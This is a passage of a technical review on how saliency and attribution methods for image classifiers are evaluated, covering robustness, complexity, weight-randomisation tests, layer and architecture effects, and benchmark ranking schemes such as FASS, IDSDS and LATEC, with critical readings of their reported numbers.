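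In practice, testers usually try a number of random changes and take the worst result, which can only underestimate the true maximum. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, search for harmful changes instead. They take the $k$ highest-scored pixels in the original map and adjust the image so that the average score of those pixels falls, while keeping the predicted class the same and the change too small to notice. They tested ten methods on eight networks and three medical datasets and found that the maps were often unstable. Some methods clearly resisted these deliberate changes better than others. Under ordinary corruption such as JPEG compression, the best method depended on whether they compared maps pixel by pixel or allowed for small shifts between neighbouring pixels.

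### When the model itself is unstable

If a small change in the image makes the network use different evidence, a faithful map must change too, so a high maximum sensitivity may correctly reflect the network's behaviour. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) give an example of small changes affecting a network in *Rethinking Robustness*. They added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image, and the network misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent.

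The FASS benchmark of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar avoids the clearest cases with its filter for unchanged predictions. It applies five changes to each image: a rotation by 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, a 50 per cent increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. The score is the average of three measures,

$$\mathrm{FASS} = \tfrac13\Big(\mathrm{SSIM} + \tfrac{\rho+1}{2} + J_{100}\Big).$$

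SSIM compares local brightness and structure in windows of 11 × 11 pixels, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two maps. $J_{100}$ is the number of positions among the 100 highest-scoring in both maps, divided by the number among the 100 highest-scoring in at least one. The benchmark covers about 70,000 images and four networks, three convolutional ones and ViT-B/16. GradientSHAP, one of the four methods, is related to Integrated Gradients and uses random sampling. The last three columns show the parts of the ImageNet score.

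| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO | SSIM | Rescaled rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 |

The order of the methods is the same on all three datasets, but several of the scores are easy to misread. The rescaling turns a correlation of 0 into 0.5, so LIME's score of 0.582 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16, and the score for Integrated Gradients corresponds to 0.21. A correlation of 0.16 hardly supports Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's claim that LIME preserves the order of the features comparatively well.

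The form of the map also affects the results. FASS compares scores at the same position in both maps, even after a rotation. At 15 degrees, a point 80 pixels from the centre moves by about 21 pixels, so a precise map that correctly follows the object is penalised, while a Grad-CAM map with cells 32 pixels wide changes less. With LIME, all the pixels in the best segment are tied, so the choice of which ones count towards the top-100 overlap is arbitrary.

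Grad-CAM's high score may also be due to blank maps on ViT-B/16, where the benchmark computes it at the final encoder block. If this means the output of that block, the gradient is zero at every patch and all the maps are blank. Two blank maps have an SSIM of exactly 1, so they would count as perfectly stable. Jia and colleagues' stability measure treated blank maps as having no similarity to anything, so under that measure they would count as completely unstable.

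The benchmark's comparison between kinds of change is weaker than its comparison between methods. Rotations and shifts together scored 0.497, brightness and noise 0.557, and JPEG compression 0.576. But shifts left the prediction unchanged in at most 0.6 per cent of cases, surprisingly few for networks that normally train on randomly cropped images. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore acknowledge that they are mainly comparing rotation with noise. They also conclude that the choice of method matters more than the choice of network, because scores differ by 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients but by at most 0.09 between networks for the same method. However, the figures for individual networks are doubtful, because the paper gives 0.790 as Grad-CAM's lowest score for any network on ImageNet but reports a lower average of 0.722.

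### Similar outputs as well as similar inputs

A network can keep the same top class while its confidence collapses, and FASS would still compare the two maps. Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two images as similar only if the logit of the predicted class, $F_y$, is also close. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average change in the map over such images:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\big\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(\tilde x)\big\|_2, \qquad |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta, \quad \|x - \tilde x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

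where $\delta$ and $\rho$ are now upper limits on the two differences.

To find suitable images, they train a generative adversarial network for every image they test. One part produces altered versions of the image, and the other is trained to distinguish them from the original. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

The comparison used two networks for each of three datasets, one trained properly and one trained for only an epoch or two. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. An existing sensitivity measure, which compares an image with nearby training images, ranked the explanation methods differently on the two networks. Integrated Gradients came last on the properly trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the undertrained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset.

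That is the independence from training quality they wanted, but it doesn't show that the order is right. A measure that responded only to the typical size or smoothness of each method's maps would also give a constant order. The limit on the logit is also loose. They illustrate the method with $\delta = 5$, and a fall of 5 in one logit reduces the odds of that class by a factor of almost 150. The definition requires the difference to stay below $\delta$, but the printed training loss does the opposite. It penalises an altered image whose logit has fallen by less than $\delta$ and is zero for larger falls.

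Two images can also produce the same logit for different reasons. If either of two sheep in an image is enough for the prediction, hiding one leaves the logit unchanged, but a faithful map should no longer mark the hidden sheep.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, measured by correlating scores with the effect of replacing pixels. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient were less robust and had higher fidelity. The researchers ask whether there is a general trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. In the model 3*a* + *b*, the gradients stay constant under small changes to the input, while the contributions 3*a* and *b* predict the effect of removing a feature.

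### Simplicity without regard to position

Complexity measures reward maps that concentrate their scores on few features. One common measure is the entropy of the scores,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|},$$

which is 0 if one pixel has the entire attribution and $\ln d$ if all $d$ pixels have equal scores. Sparseness measures how unequal the scores are, and effective complexity is based on how many features matter.

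None of these measures uses the positions of the pixels. A solid square of 1,024 equally scored pixels has an entropy of ln 1,024 = 6.93, and so does a map with the same 1,024 pixels scattered across the image. Maps from coarse grids also score worse because they are enlarged. A Grad-CAM map with a single active cell on a 7 × 7 grid becomes a smooth blob with an entropy of about 7.93, the same as an even spread over 2,800 separate pixels, so it is rated more complex than the 1,024 scattered pixels.

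When Klein and colleagues compared 17 methods on images in LATEC, layer-wise relevance propagation ranked as the simplest on all three complexity measures. Grad-CAM had an average rank of 12.0, eleventh overall, and attention rollout had an average rank of 15.7. Yet the researchers thought the class activation and attention maps looked more localised and less noisy than many maps with better ranks. The three measures agree closely, but this is weak evidence that the ranking is right because none of them takes position into account.

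They recommend developing new measures or returning to well-designed user studies. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a controlled study of this kind when they introduced Grad-CAM. They chose photographs containing two kinds of object, showed 43 crowd workers a map for one of them, and asked which object it depicted. With guided backpropagation, the workers were right 44 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Multiplying the guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM raised this to 61 per cent. Guided backpropagation has an average complexity rank of 4.7 in LATEC, far better than Grad-CAM's, so a low complexity score did not make its maps informative to these workers. However, the study tested whether people could identify the class, which is only one part of what makes a map easy to understand.

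### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output towards the input, and comparing each new map with the original. Some popular methods produced much the same map for a randomised network.

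*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the test and measured the similarity between the two maps with the rank correlation of their absolute scores and with HOG, which compares the directions of their edges. Values near zero mean that the map changed completely.

| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, edges | ViT-B/16, rank | ViT-B/16, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
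| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP with the ε-rule | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| LRP with the αβ-rule | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | 0.131 | 0.867 |

KernelSHAP nearly passes by one measure and fails badly by the other. Its segments come from the image, so their outlines stay in place even when all their scores change. Integrated Gradients retains part of the image because of its factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. With a black baseline, this factor keeps bright objects visible even if the gradients are random.

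In 2020, Sixt and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for some of the failures. Some rules, including the z⁺-rule, pass relevance back through matrices with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to give nearly the same pattern whatever it starts from. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends two thirds of its relevance to the input in the same position and one third to the other. Relevance that starts entirely on the first neuron splits 67 to 33 after one layer, 56 to 44 after two and 52 to 48 after three. If it starts on the second neuron, the split after three layers is 48 to 52. The starting point then makes almost no difference, so the later layers and the choice of class barely affect the map.

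Binder and colleagues questioned the test itself in 2023, arguing that similarity can stay deceptively high because randomising from the output downwards preserves structure from the input and the scale of the activations. An untrained convolutional network also responds to edges, so faithful maps of a trained and an untrained network may both show them. In the 2026 experiment, the "fully" randomised ViT-B/16 still had its trained normalisation layers, position embeddings and CLS token, as well as the weights that produce queries, keys and values.

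Passing the test is also weak evidence. For ViT-B/16, gradient saliency has the lowest rank correlation in the table but also one of the worst pixel-removal scores.

### Different calculations behind similar maps

*Playing the Network Backward* adds a comparison of the backward calculations that produce the maps. It treats each calculation as a set of paths from the output to the pixels, with a probability $\Pi(\zeta)$ for each path $\zeta$. The Hellinger distance between networks A and B is then

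$$D = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}},$$

which is 0 if all the probabilities are equal and 1 if the networks have no path in common.

Two networks can produce identical maps through entirely different paths. Suppose network A reaches pixel 1 through hidden neuron 1 and pixel 2 through hidden neuron 2, each with probability ½. Network B reaches pixel 1 through neuron 2 and pixel 2 through neuron 1, with the same probabilities. Both maps give each pixel a score of ½, but the distance between the calculations is 1.

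Similarly, the αβ-rule's maps for the trained and randomised ViT-B/16 networks had a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of any method, but the distance between the calculations was close to 0.956, the average for two independently randomised networks. Across individual images, the distance was almost unrelated to how much the map changed, with correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

This result is less striking because the distance is also large in many other comparisons. For the αβ-rule on ViT-B/16, the explanations of two different photographs of the same class, computed on the same trained network, have an average distance of 0.789. On VGG-16 that distance is 1.000, the maximum, so the measure cannot distinguish randomising the network from changing the photograph.

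The paper states that a map's failure on the original test still counts despite this finding, because a user sees the map and not the paths behind it. It traces the problem to the step where the method adds up all the paths that end at the same pixel, which removes much of the backward calculation's dependence on the learned weights.

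## How the choice of layer and architecture changes the scores

In comparisons of Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients, the two methods usually explain different functions. At the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Grad-CAM explains how three fully connected layers turn a grid of features into a class score, while Integrated Gradients also has to explain the thirteen convolutions before them. Grad-CAM's task is easier because features in the last convolution already respond to whole objects.

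### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues separated the effect of depth from the effect of the method by splitting the network in two:

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big).$$

They split each network into its early layers, $f_{\text{pre}}$, and the remaining layers, $f_{\text{explain}}$. They treated $f_{\text{pre}}$ as fixed preprocessing and applied every method to $f_{\text{explain}}$, which takes the feature maps from $f_{\text{pre}}$ as input. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains no layers, the method explains the whole network, starting from the pixels. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutions, the method explains the same part of the network as Grad-CAM usually does. They made 2,000 attribution maps per method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-152. They scored the maps with the grid pointing game,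 in which a uniform map gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 1.

Integrated Gradients and input times gradient localised poorly at the pixels, but at the last layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Occlusion also improved with depth. Grad-CAM got worse towards the input, and its median score fell below 0.25 at the input of VGG19, where it has only one weight per colour channel and so can't treat the same colour differently in two photographs. The pattern was similar in seven convolutional networks, including GoogLeNet and ResNeXt. Integrated Gradients improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM stayed poor until close to the last layer.

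RISE still did poorly at every depth, and plain gradients did not catch up at the last layer. In networks that end in global average pooling, a plain gradient map at that layer is uniform and scores exactly 0.25 for every image.

On ResNet-152, the agreement between the other methods follows from algebra. Only pooling and one linear layer come after the last feature maps, so input times gradient, summed over the channels, is

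$$\sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\,M^c_{ij},$$

which is the original class activation map divided by the number of cells. The pointing game counts only positive attribution, and Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part of the same map. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also returns this map, because the rest of the network is linear. Occlusion with zeros returns a blurred copy of it. These methods can differ on ResNet-152 only in details such as whether the user discards negative values before or after enlarging the map. VGG19 has fully connected layers after its last convolution, so the similar scores there are a real finding about the methods.

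Much of the noise in pixel-level gradient maps comes from the convolutional layers. Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last of these layers, so it doesn't explain the ones before it. Its map shows which cells in that layer the classifier used, but not which pixels produced the features in them. For example, a cell over grass may be active because of a dog beside it.

### Smoothing pixel maps

As mentioned earlier, Rao and colleagues blurred pixel maps to try to make explanations of the whole network localise as well as Grad-CAM. Their kernels were up to 257 pixels wide, on grids of 448 × 448 pixels. With the widest kernel, Integrated Gradients on VGG19 localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. To check whether the methods succeeded on the same photographs, they correlated the localisation scores of each pixel map with those of last-layer Grad-CAM.

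| Pixel map | VGG19, no blur | VGG19, best kernel | ResNet-152, no blur | ResNet-152, best kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* reports almost the same rise for Integrated Gradients on VGG11, from 0.34 to 0.80. These correlations are between scores, not maps, so two methods could both score well on the easy photographs while marking different parts of them.

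The kernel that gave the correlation of 0.78 is 129 pixels wide and has a standard deviation of 32 pixels, the width of one Grad-CAM cell on ResNet-50. Blurring at this scale removes most of the fine detail that is the usual reason for using pixel-level explanations. The effect of blurring also suggests that part of Grad-CAM's advantage in localisation comes from its coarse grid, as well as from its shorter path through the network.

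### One test on several architectures

Hesse and colleagues also used their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) to compare networks that differ in architecture, depth, width and normalisation. They count a network's attributions as more correct if most of the methods they tested score higher on it. They plot the scores but don't list their values, so the table gives only the direction of each difference from ResNet-50. Accuracies are percentages for the fine-tuned networks.

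| Network | IDSDS against ResNet-50 | Accuracy, intact image | Accuracy, most damaging patch missing | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | higher | 70.6 | 43.4 | 27.1 |
| VGG-16 | higher | 72.1 | 46.3 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | higher | 75.1 | 49.3 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or biases | higher still | 73.3 | 48.1 | 25.2 |
| ResNet-50 | reference | 76.9 | 54.0 | 23.0 |
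| ResNet-101 | lower | 77.9 | 55.9 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-152 | lower still | 78.8 | 57.5 | 21.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | lower | 78.5 | 57.7 | 20.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | lower | 82.7 | 64.6 | 18.2 |

Every network more accurate than ResNet-50 has a lower IDSDS, and every less accurate network has a higher one. Hesse and colleagues present this as the first large-scale empirical confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. For the same gain in accuracy, making a ResNet deeper lowers the IDSDS more than making it wider.

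The losses in the last column suggest another interpretation, that the lower scores reflect the test more than the explanations. All the networks with a lower IDSDS than ResNet-50 also lose less accuracy when their most damaging patch is missing. If no single patch matters much, the falls in the logit are probably small and close together, and their order is hard for any map to predict. An accurate network may have more backup evidence, which a test that removes one patch at a time cannot detect. But a small loss doesn't always go with a low score, since BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small squares, loses only 13 points and has by far the highest IDSDS.

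**Biases.** The effect of biases has a clearer mechanism. Consider one neuron with the output ReLU(2*x* − 4) at *x* = 3. The output is 2, and setting *x* to zero lowers it by 2, but input times gradient gives *x* a score of 6. Without the bias, the output, the fall and the score are all 6. More generally, a ReLU network without biases or normalisation layers satisfies

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for } \alpha > 0,$$

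so its gradient is the same at every point on the straight line from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline then equals input times gradient, and both add up to the logit.

Removing batch normalisation raised the score of every method that Hesse and colleagues examined. Batch normalisation adds constants of its own, so removing it also removes some of the biases. They consider this a possible reason for the improvement, along with some harmful effect of the normalisation itself.

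The experiments on depth, normalisation and biases gave the same results when repeated with VGG networks, so these findings are better supported than the ranking of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. These three networks differ in training as well as architecture, and there is only one set of pretrained weights for each. The check with five random seeds repeated the fine-tuning, not the original training. Explaining the logit instead of the softmax output gave better scores on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

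XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, tended to score highest on the networks with a high IDSDS, while Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline scored highest on those with a low IDSDS. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the last layer is enough to explain a simple network, but that a more complex one requires a method that considers all the layers.

### The native-readout hypothesis

Jia and colleagues propose the native-readout hypothesis to explain why a method should suit one architecture better than another. They suggest that an explanation's faithfulness depends on how far its calculation is from the one the network uses to make its prediction. In a vision transformer, attention carries information from the patches to the CLS token, and attention rollout reads those attention matrices directly. Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients, so they consider it further from the network's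 own calculation. A coarser map also increases this distance.

They make five predictions. Methods that read the network directly should get better deletion and insertion scores. The ranking of the networks should be unrelated to their accuracy and stay the same when they are retrained. Using RISE, which treats every network alike, should remove most of the differences between them. Swin should suit Grad-CAM even though it is a transformer, because it keeps a grid of features to the end.

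In one study, researchers trained four networks from scratch, three times each, on WM-811K, a collection of wafer maps. One network, ResNet18+CBAM, is a ResNet-18 with attention gates added after each stage. One training run of Swin-Tiny failed, with a balanced accuracy of 23.4 per cent, and they replaced it with a run from another random seed. For each run, they explained the predictions for 198 wafers and set pixels to zero in order of their scores.

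The table shows deletion scores, for which lower is better. The first column of numbers averages the three runs, and the others come from one run per network. RISE is scored by replacing deleted pixels with zeros, and the last column repeats the native method's test with a blurred fill.

| Network and native method | Native method | Random order | RISE | Native method, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
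| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Rollout on ViT-Tiny did best with zeros. It had the lowest (best) score in eight of the nine wafer classes, and the four networks ranked in the same order in every run. On the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, it scored 0.216 and the others scored between 0.452 and 0.554, so ViT-Tiny's mistakes don't explain its lead.

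The abstract overstates the lead in one of the three comparisons. It gives an effect size above 1.1 for all three, where the effect size is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The paper's table gives 1.21 for DenseNet121 and 1.13 for ResNet18+CBAM, but only about 0.95 for Swin-Tiny, which is still a large effect. The printed means and standard deviations confirm the lower figure, since (0.432 − 0.211) / 0.233 = 0.95.

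The Grad-CAM maps contributed little to Swin-Tiny's scores, as a comparison with a random order shows. In the run used for that comparison, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.440 with Grad-CAM and 0.475 with a random order. Its insertion score (higher is better) was slightly worse with Grad-CAM than with a random order, at 0.448 against 0.453. Swin-Tiny's place between ViT-Tiny and the convolutional networks is therefore due in good part to its confidence falling sooner whatever the order. The results on wafers show that Grad-CAM can be computed on Swin-Tiny, but they are weak evidence that it explains the model well.

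The order of the three Grad-CAM networks also depends on how many pixels the test removes. DenseNet121 comes last over the whole curve, but first of the three when the test removes only the top 10 per cent of pixels. Its confidence then falls by 0.14, compared with 0.09 for Swin-Tiny and 0.05 for ResNet18+CBAM. The confidence of ViT-Tiny with rollout falls by 0.49.

The four networks' ranking by accuracy is the exact reverse of their ranking by deletion score. Their macro-F1, which averages classification quality over the nine classes, is 0.747, 0.792, 0.849 and 0.853 in the order of the table. Jia and colleagues consider their prediction about accuracy confirmed because the most accurate networks did not get the best deletion scores. But a perfect reversal is poor evidence that accuracy and deletion scores are unrelated, even though four networks are too few to establish a relationship.

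### RISE, blurring and the coarse grid

With RISE, all four networks had deletion scores between 0.091 and 0.130. Jia and colleagues conclude that the native methods' scores differ because of the methods, not because of what the networks learned. This is probably right, since RISE found a map with a good deletion score for every network. But RISE has an advantage in this test because its masks set parts of the image to zero, which is also how the deletion score removes pixels. Scoring the RISE maps with a blurred fill would have shown how much this match helps, but only the native methods were tested that way. Scores around 0.1 also leave little room for the networks to differ.

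With a blurred fill, the ranking of the native methods changed almost completely, with ResNet18+CBAM first and the two transformers last. Jia and colleagues explain that rollout marks small, scattered patches, and that blurring these mixes in neighbouring pixels that still show the defect. They prefer zeros for wafer maps because zero is the background value, but they acknowledge that a wafer with holes in the middle is unlike anything in the training data. There is no random-order baseline for the blurred fill, so it is unclear whether any of the four maps beat chance there.

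Grid size is a simpler explanation for much of the original gap. ViT-Tiny divides the 64 × 64 pixel wafer image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, so rollout assigns 256 scores. Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny has only 2 × 2 cells, and the last stage of a standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet121 is equally coarse. A four-cell map can determine little more than the order in which quarters of the wafer are removed. RISE used masks of 8 × 8 cells on the same networks and scored far better. An easy test would be to average the rollout map down to four cells and score it again.

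### What the ablations separate

Each network had its own explanation method, so Jia and colleagues ran two further tests on ViT-Tiny to find out why rollout scored better. One used only the last layer's attention from the CLS token to the patches, and scored 0.367, which is better than the random order's 0.480 but worse than rollout's 0.211. This attention therefore does find relevant pixels on this network. Its map has the same 256 cells as rollout's, so following attention through all twelve layers accounts for 0.156 of the roughly 0.30 gap between rollout and the convolutional networks.

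The comparison of rollout with Grad-CAM on the wafers therefore has the flaw that Rao and colleagues pointed out in comparisons of pixel gradients with Grad-CAM, which is that one method covers the whole network and the other only the end of it. On the wafers, the method that covers more layers scores better, though it scored worse in the pointing game.

The other test applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny and probably produced blank maps because of its target layer. The *cam visualization* documentation for the software library MMPretrain also warns against using that layer. The test therefore provides no evidence that gradients explain a vision transformer less faithfully than attention does.

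### The photographs of manufactured goods

Jia and colleagues also applied the test to MVTec AD. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to tell good products from defective ones. They then explained predictions for 200 defective products, using one training run per network. Overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the true defect, divided by the area the two cover together.

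| Network and native method | Deletion, native | Deletion, RISE | Overlap, native | Overlap, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

Rollout went from the best native deletion score to the worst, although it had the best overlap with the defects. The networks no longer looked alike under RISE, which did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that have a grid. Jia and colleagues emphasise that Swin-Tiny's results here resembled those of the convolutional networks, and conclude that Grad-CAM's performance depends on whether a network keeps a spatial grid, not on whether it uses convolutions or attention.

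This fits their prediction, but grid size could also explain it. The images are 256 pixels wide, so Swin-Tiny's last grid has 8 × 8 cells instead of the 2 × 2 it had on the wafers, and Grad-CAM can rank much smaller parts of the image. The networks also differ in accuracy, with ViT-Tiny at 87 per cent and the others at 92 to 94.

The deletion score may not work on this task. DenseNet121 with RISE has a deletion score of 0.938 and an insertion score of 0.937, so the network stayed about 94 per cent confident on average whether the top-scored pixels were removed first or restored first. A likely reason is that a product looks defective when any of its parts are blanked out. RISE would then get nearly the same output for all its masked copies, and its maps would be mostly noise. Testing a random pixel order would have shown whether the problem lies in the maps or in the task, but Jia and colleagues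 did not do this on these images.

The overlap figures are also hard to interpret. According to the supplement, the marked region is the top-scored half of the image. If a defect covers a share *d* of the image, its overlap with that region can be at most 2*d*. An average overlap of 0.244 would therefore require defects to cover at least 12 per cent of the image on average. That seems high for a dataset with many small defects, so the threshold used may not be the one described.

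Swin shows that Grad-CAM can produce a map at a transformer's last stage, as expected from the path of the gradient. But the hypothesis also links how a network reads out its prediction to how faithful the map is. Testing that link would require comparing the same methods on both kinds of transformer, but rollout isn't defined for Swin, and the only Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny came from a layer where the method could not work.

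Results on ImageNet count against the idea that rollout is especially faithful to networks with a CLS token. On ViT-B/16, Hesse and colleagues ranked rollout in the middle, while Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline and Chefer and colleagues' method tied for first. Rollout also did far worse than AttnLRP on the same architecture in Achtibat and colleagues' removal test.

### Changing only the classifier

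In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the readout by freezing the trained body of each network and training only a new classifier on top of it, which had less than 10 per cent of the parameters. They varied the loss function used to train this classifier. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, applies a softmax to all the logits together, while binary cross-entropy treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question.

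The difference matters because, as the example of the blank class activation map showed, a softmax ignores any amount added to all the logits. Suppose an image of a ship gets a logit of 2 for "ship" and −3 for "lorry". The softmax gives "ship" a probability of 0.993, and it still does if both logits rise by 4, to 6 and 1. As a separate yes-or-no answer, however, the probability of "lorry" rises from 0.05 to 0.73, which binary cross-entropy penalises. Cross-entropy leaves the classifier free to add the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class:

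$$w'_c = w_c + \Delta w .$$

The predictions stay the same, but every class's output now also depends on features that are not specific to that class. This can change an explanation's score. Gairola and colleagues constructed two classifiers with identical predictions and used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the class "bighorn" in each. The share of positive relevance that fell on the correct photograph in the grid was 65.7 per cent for one classifier and 11.9 per cent for the other.

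Training the classifier with binary cross-entropy also gave better localisation, better results when pixels were removed, and more compact maps. This was true for convolutional networks and vision transformers, whether the rest of the network had been trained with labels, without labels or on captions. The classifier's loss mattered much more than how the rest of the network had been trained.

The maps that score worse may still be faithful. If a logit contains a large part that all classes share, a map that spreads over the whole grid describes that logit correctly, but it poorly explains why the network preferred this class to the others. Subtracting the average of all the classes' maps, much as the DeepLIFT paper recommends, would remove the shared part, at least for methods whose scores are proportional to the classifier's weights. The two constructed classifiers would then get the same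 map.

Differences in localisation scores across architectures may therefore partly reflect how each network's last layer was trained. The readout affects the scores, but Gairola and colleagues found large effects without changing the architecture of the body or the layer that the classifier reads.

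## Whether a ranking of methods holds across architectures

Most published tests of explanation methods used ResNet-50, and two large benchmarks have led to opposite conclusions about whether those tests are a good guide for vision transformers. Klein and colleagues conclude from LATEC that rankings of methods mostly carry over between architectures, apart from class activation maps and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Kowsar and colleagues conclude that the best method changes with the model. They found that SmoothGrad did best on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP.

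### Two ways of turning scores into ranks

LATEC averages first and ranks afterwards:

1. For each combination of method, network, dataset and metric, take the median score over 50 inputs.
2. Average these medians over the three networks and three datasets of one data type, such as images.
3. Rank the methods by this average, separately for each metric.
4. Report the mean and the standard deviation of a method's ranks over the metrics of one criterion. There are 11 metrics for faithfulness, 6 for robustness and 3 for complexity.

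Kowsar and colleagues first rank their 11 methods separately for every network, dataset and metric, then average the ranks over six metrics.

The order of these steps can determine the result. Suppose three methods get the following scores on two convolutional networks and one transformer, where higher is better.

| Method | First CNN | Second CNN | Transformer | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
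| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 2.33 |

Averaging the scores puts C first and A last, while averaging the ranks puts A first and C last. The order on the transformer is the reverse of the order on the CNNs, but this isn't visible in either column. With only one CNN, all three average ranks would be 2, so a complete reversal would look like a tie. LATEC has the same imbalance as this example, since two of its three networks for each data type count as CNNs.

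LATEC's description of the first step is also ambiguous. Its flow chart shows the 50 scores of each combination rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this would erase most differences between methods, because scores between 0.1 and 0.2 and scores between 0.8 and 0.9 would both be stretched to the same range. Another passage describes normalising per metric and dataset, which would keep the differences.

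### LATEC's separate rankings for CNNs and transformers

Klein and colleagues also publish separate rankings for the CNNs and the transformers, so any reversal between the two would be visible. The transformer ranking includes three attention methods that can't be applied to CNNs. The table covers only images, and it leaves out these three methods and renumbers the remaining 14. Expected Gradients is another name for GradientSHAP, and DeepLIFT SHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values.

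| Method | Faithfulness, CNNs | Faithfulness, transformer | Robustness, CNNs | Robustness, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 8.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 6.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 11 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 13.5 | 2 | 11 |

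Over all 14 methods, the rank correlation between the CNNs and the transformer is 0.72 for faithfulness but only 0.35 for robustness. Klein and colleagues see only minor differences between the two rankings, which is hard to reconcile with the robustness correlation. The data support their account of the exceptions much better, since the correlations rise to 0.84 for faithfulness and 0.90 for robustness without LRP and the three class activation methods.

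The exceptions are also the methods that Klein and colleagues had to change for transformers. For LRP, they used the ε- and γ-rules on CNNs, but on transformers they used a rule that keeps only positive contributions. For class activation methods on transformers, they took absolute values instead of discarding negative values as usual, because many maps would otherwise have been empty. A drop from second to eleventh place may therefore be due to the changed rule as much as the architecture. Klein and colleagues suggest replacing LRP on transformers with the method of Chefer and colleagues, and averaging class activation maps over several layers.

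For some methods, the kind of data affected rank more than the architecture did. With CNNs, Grad-CAM ranks third for faithfulness on photographs and last on 3D scans. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it ranks near the top "consistently", but it comes last of 11 methods for faithfulness on the point-cloud networks they count as CNNs.

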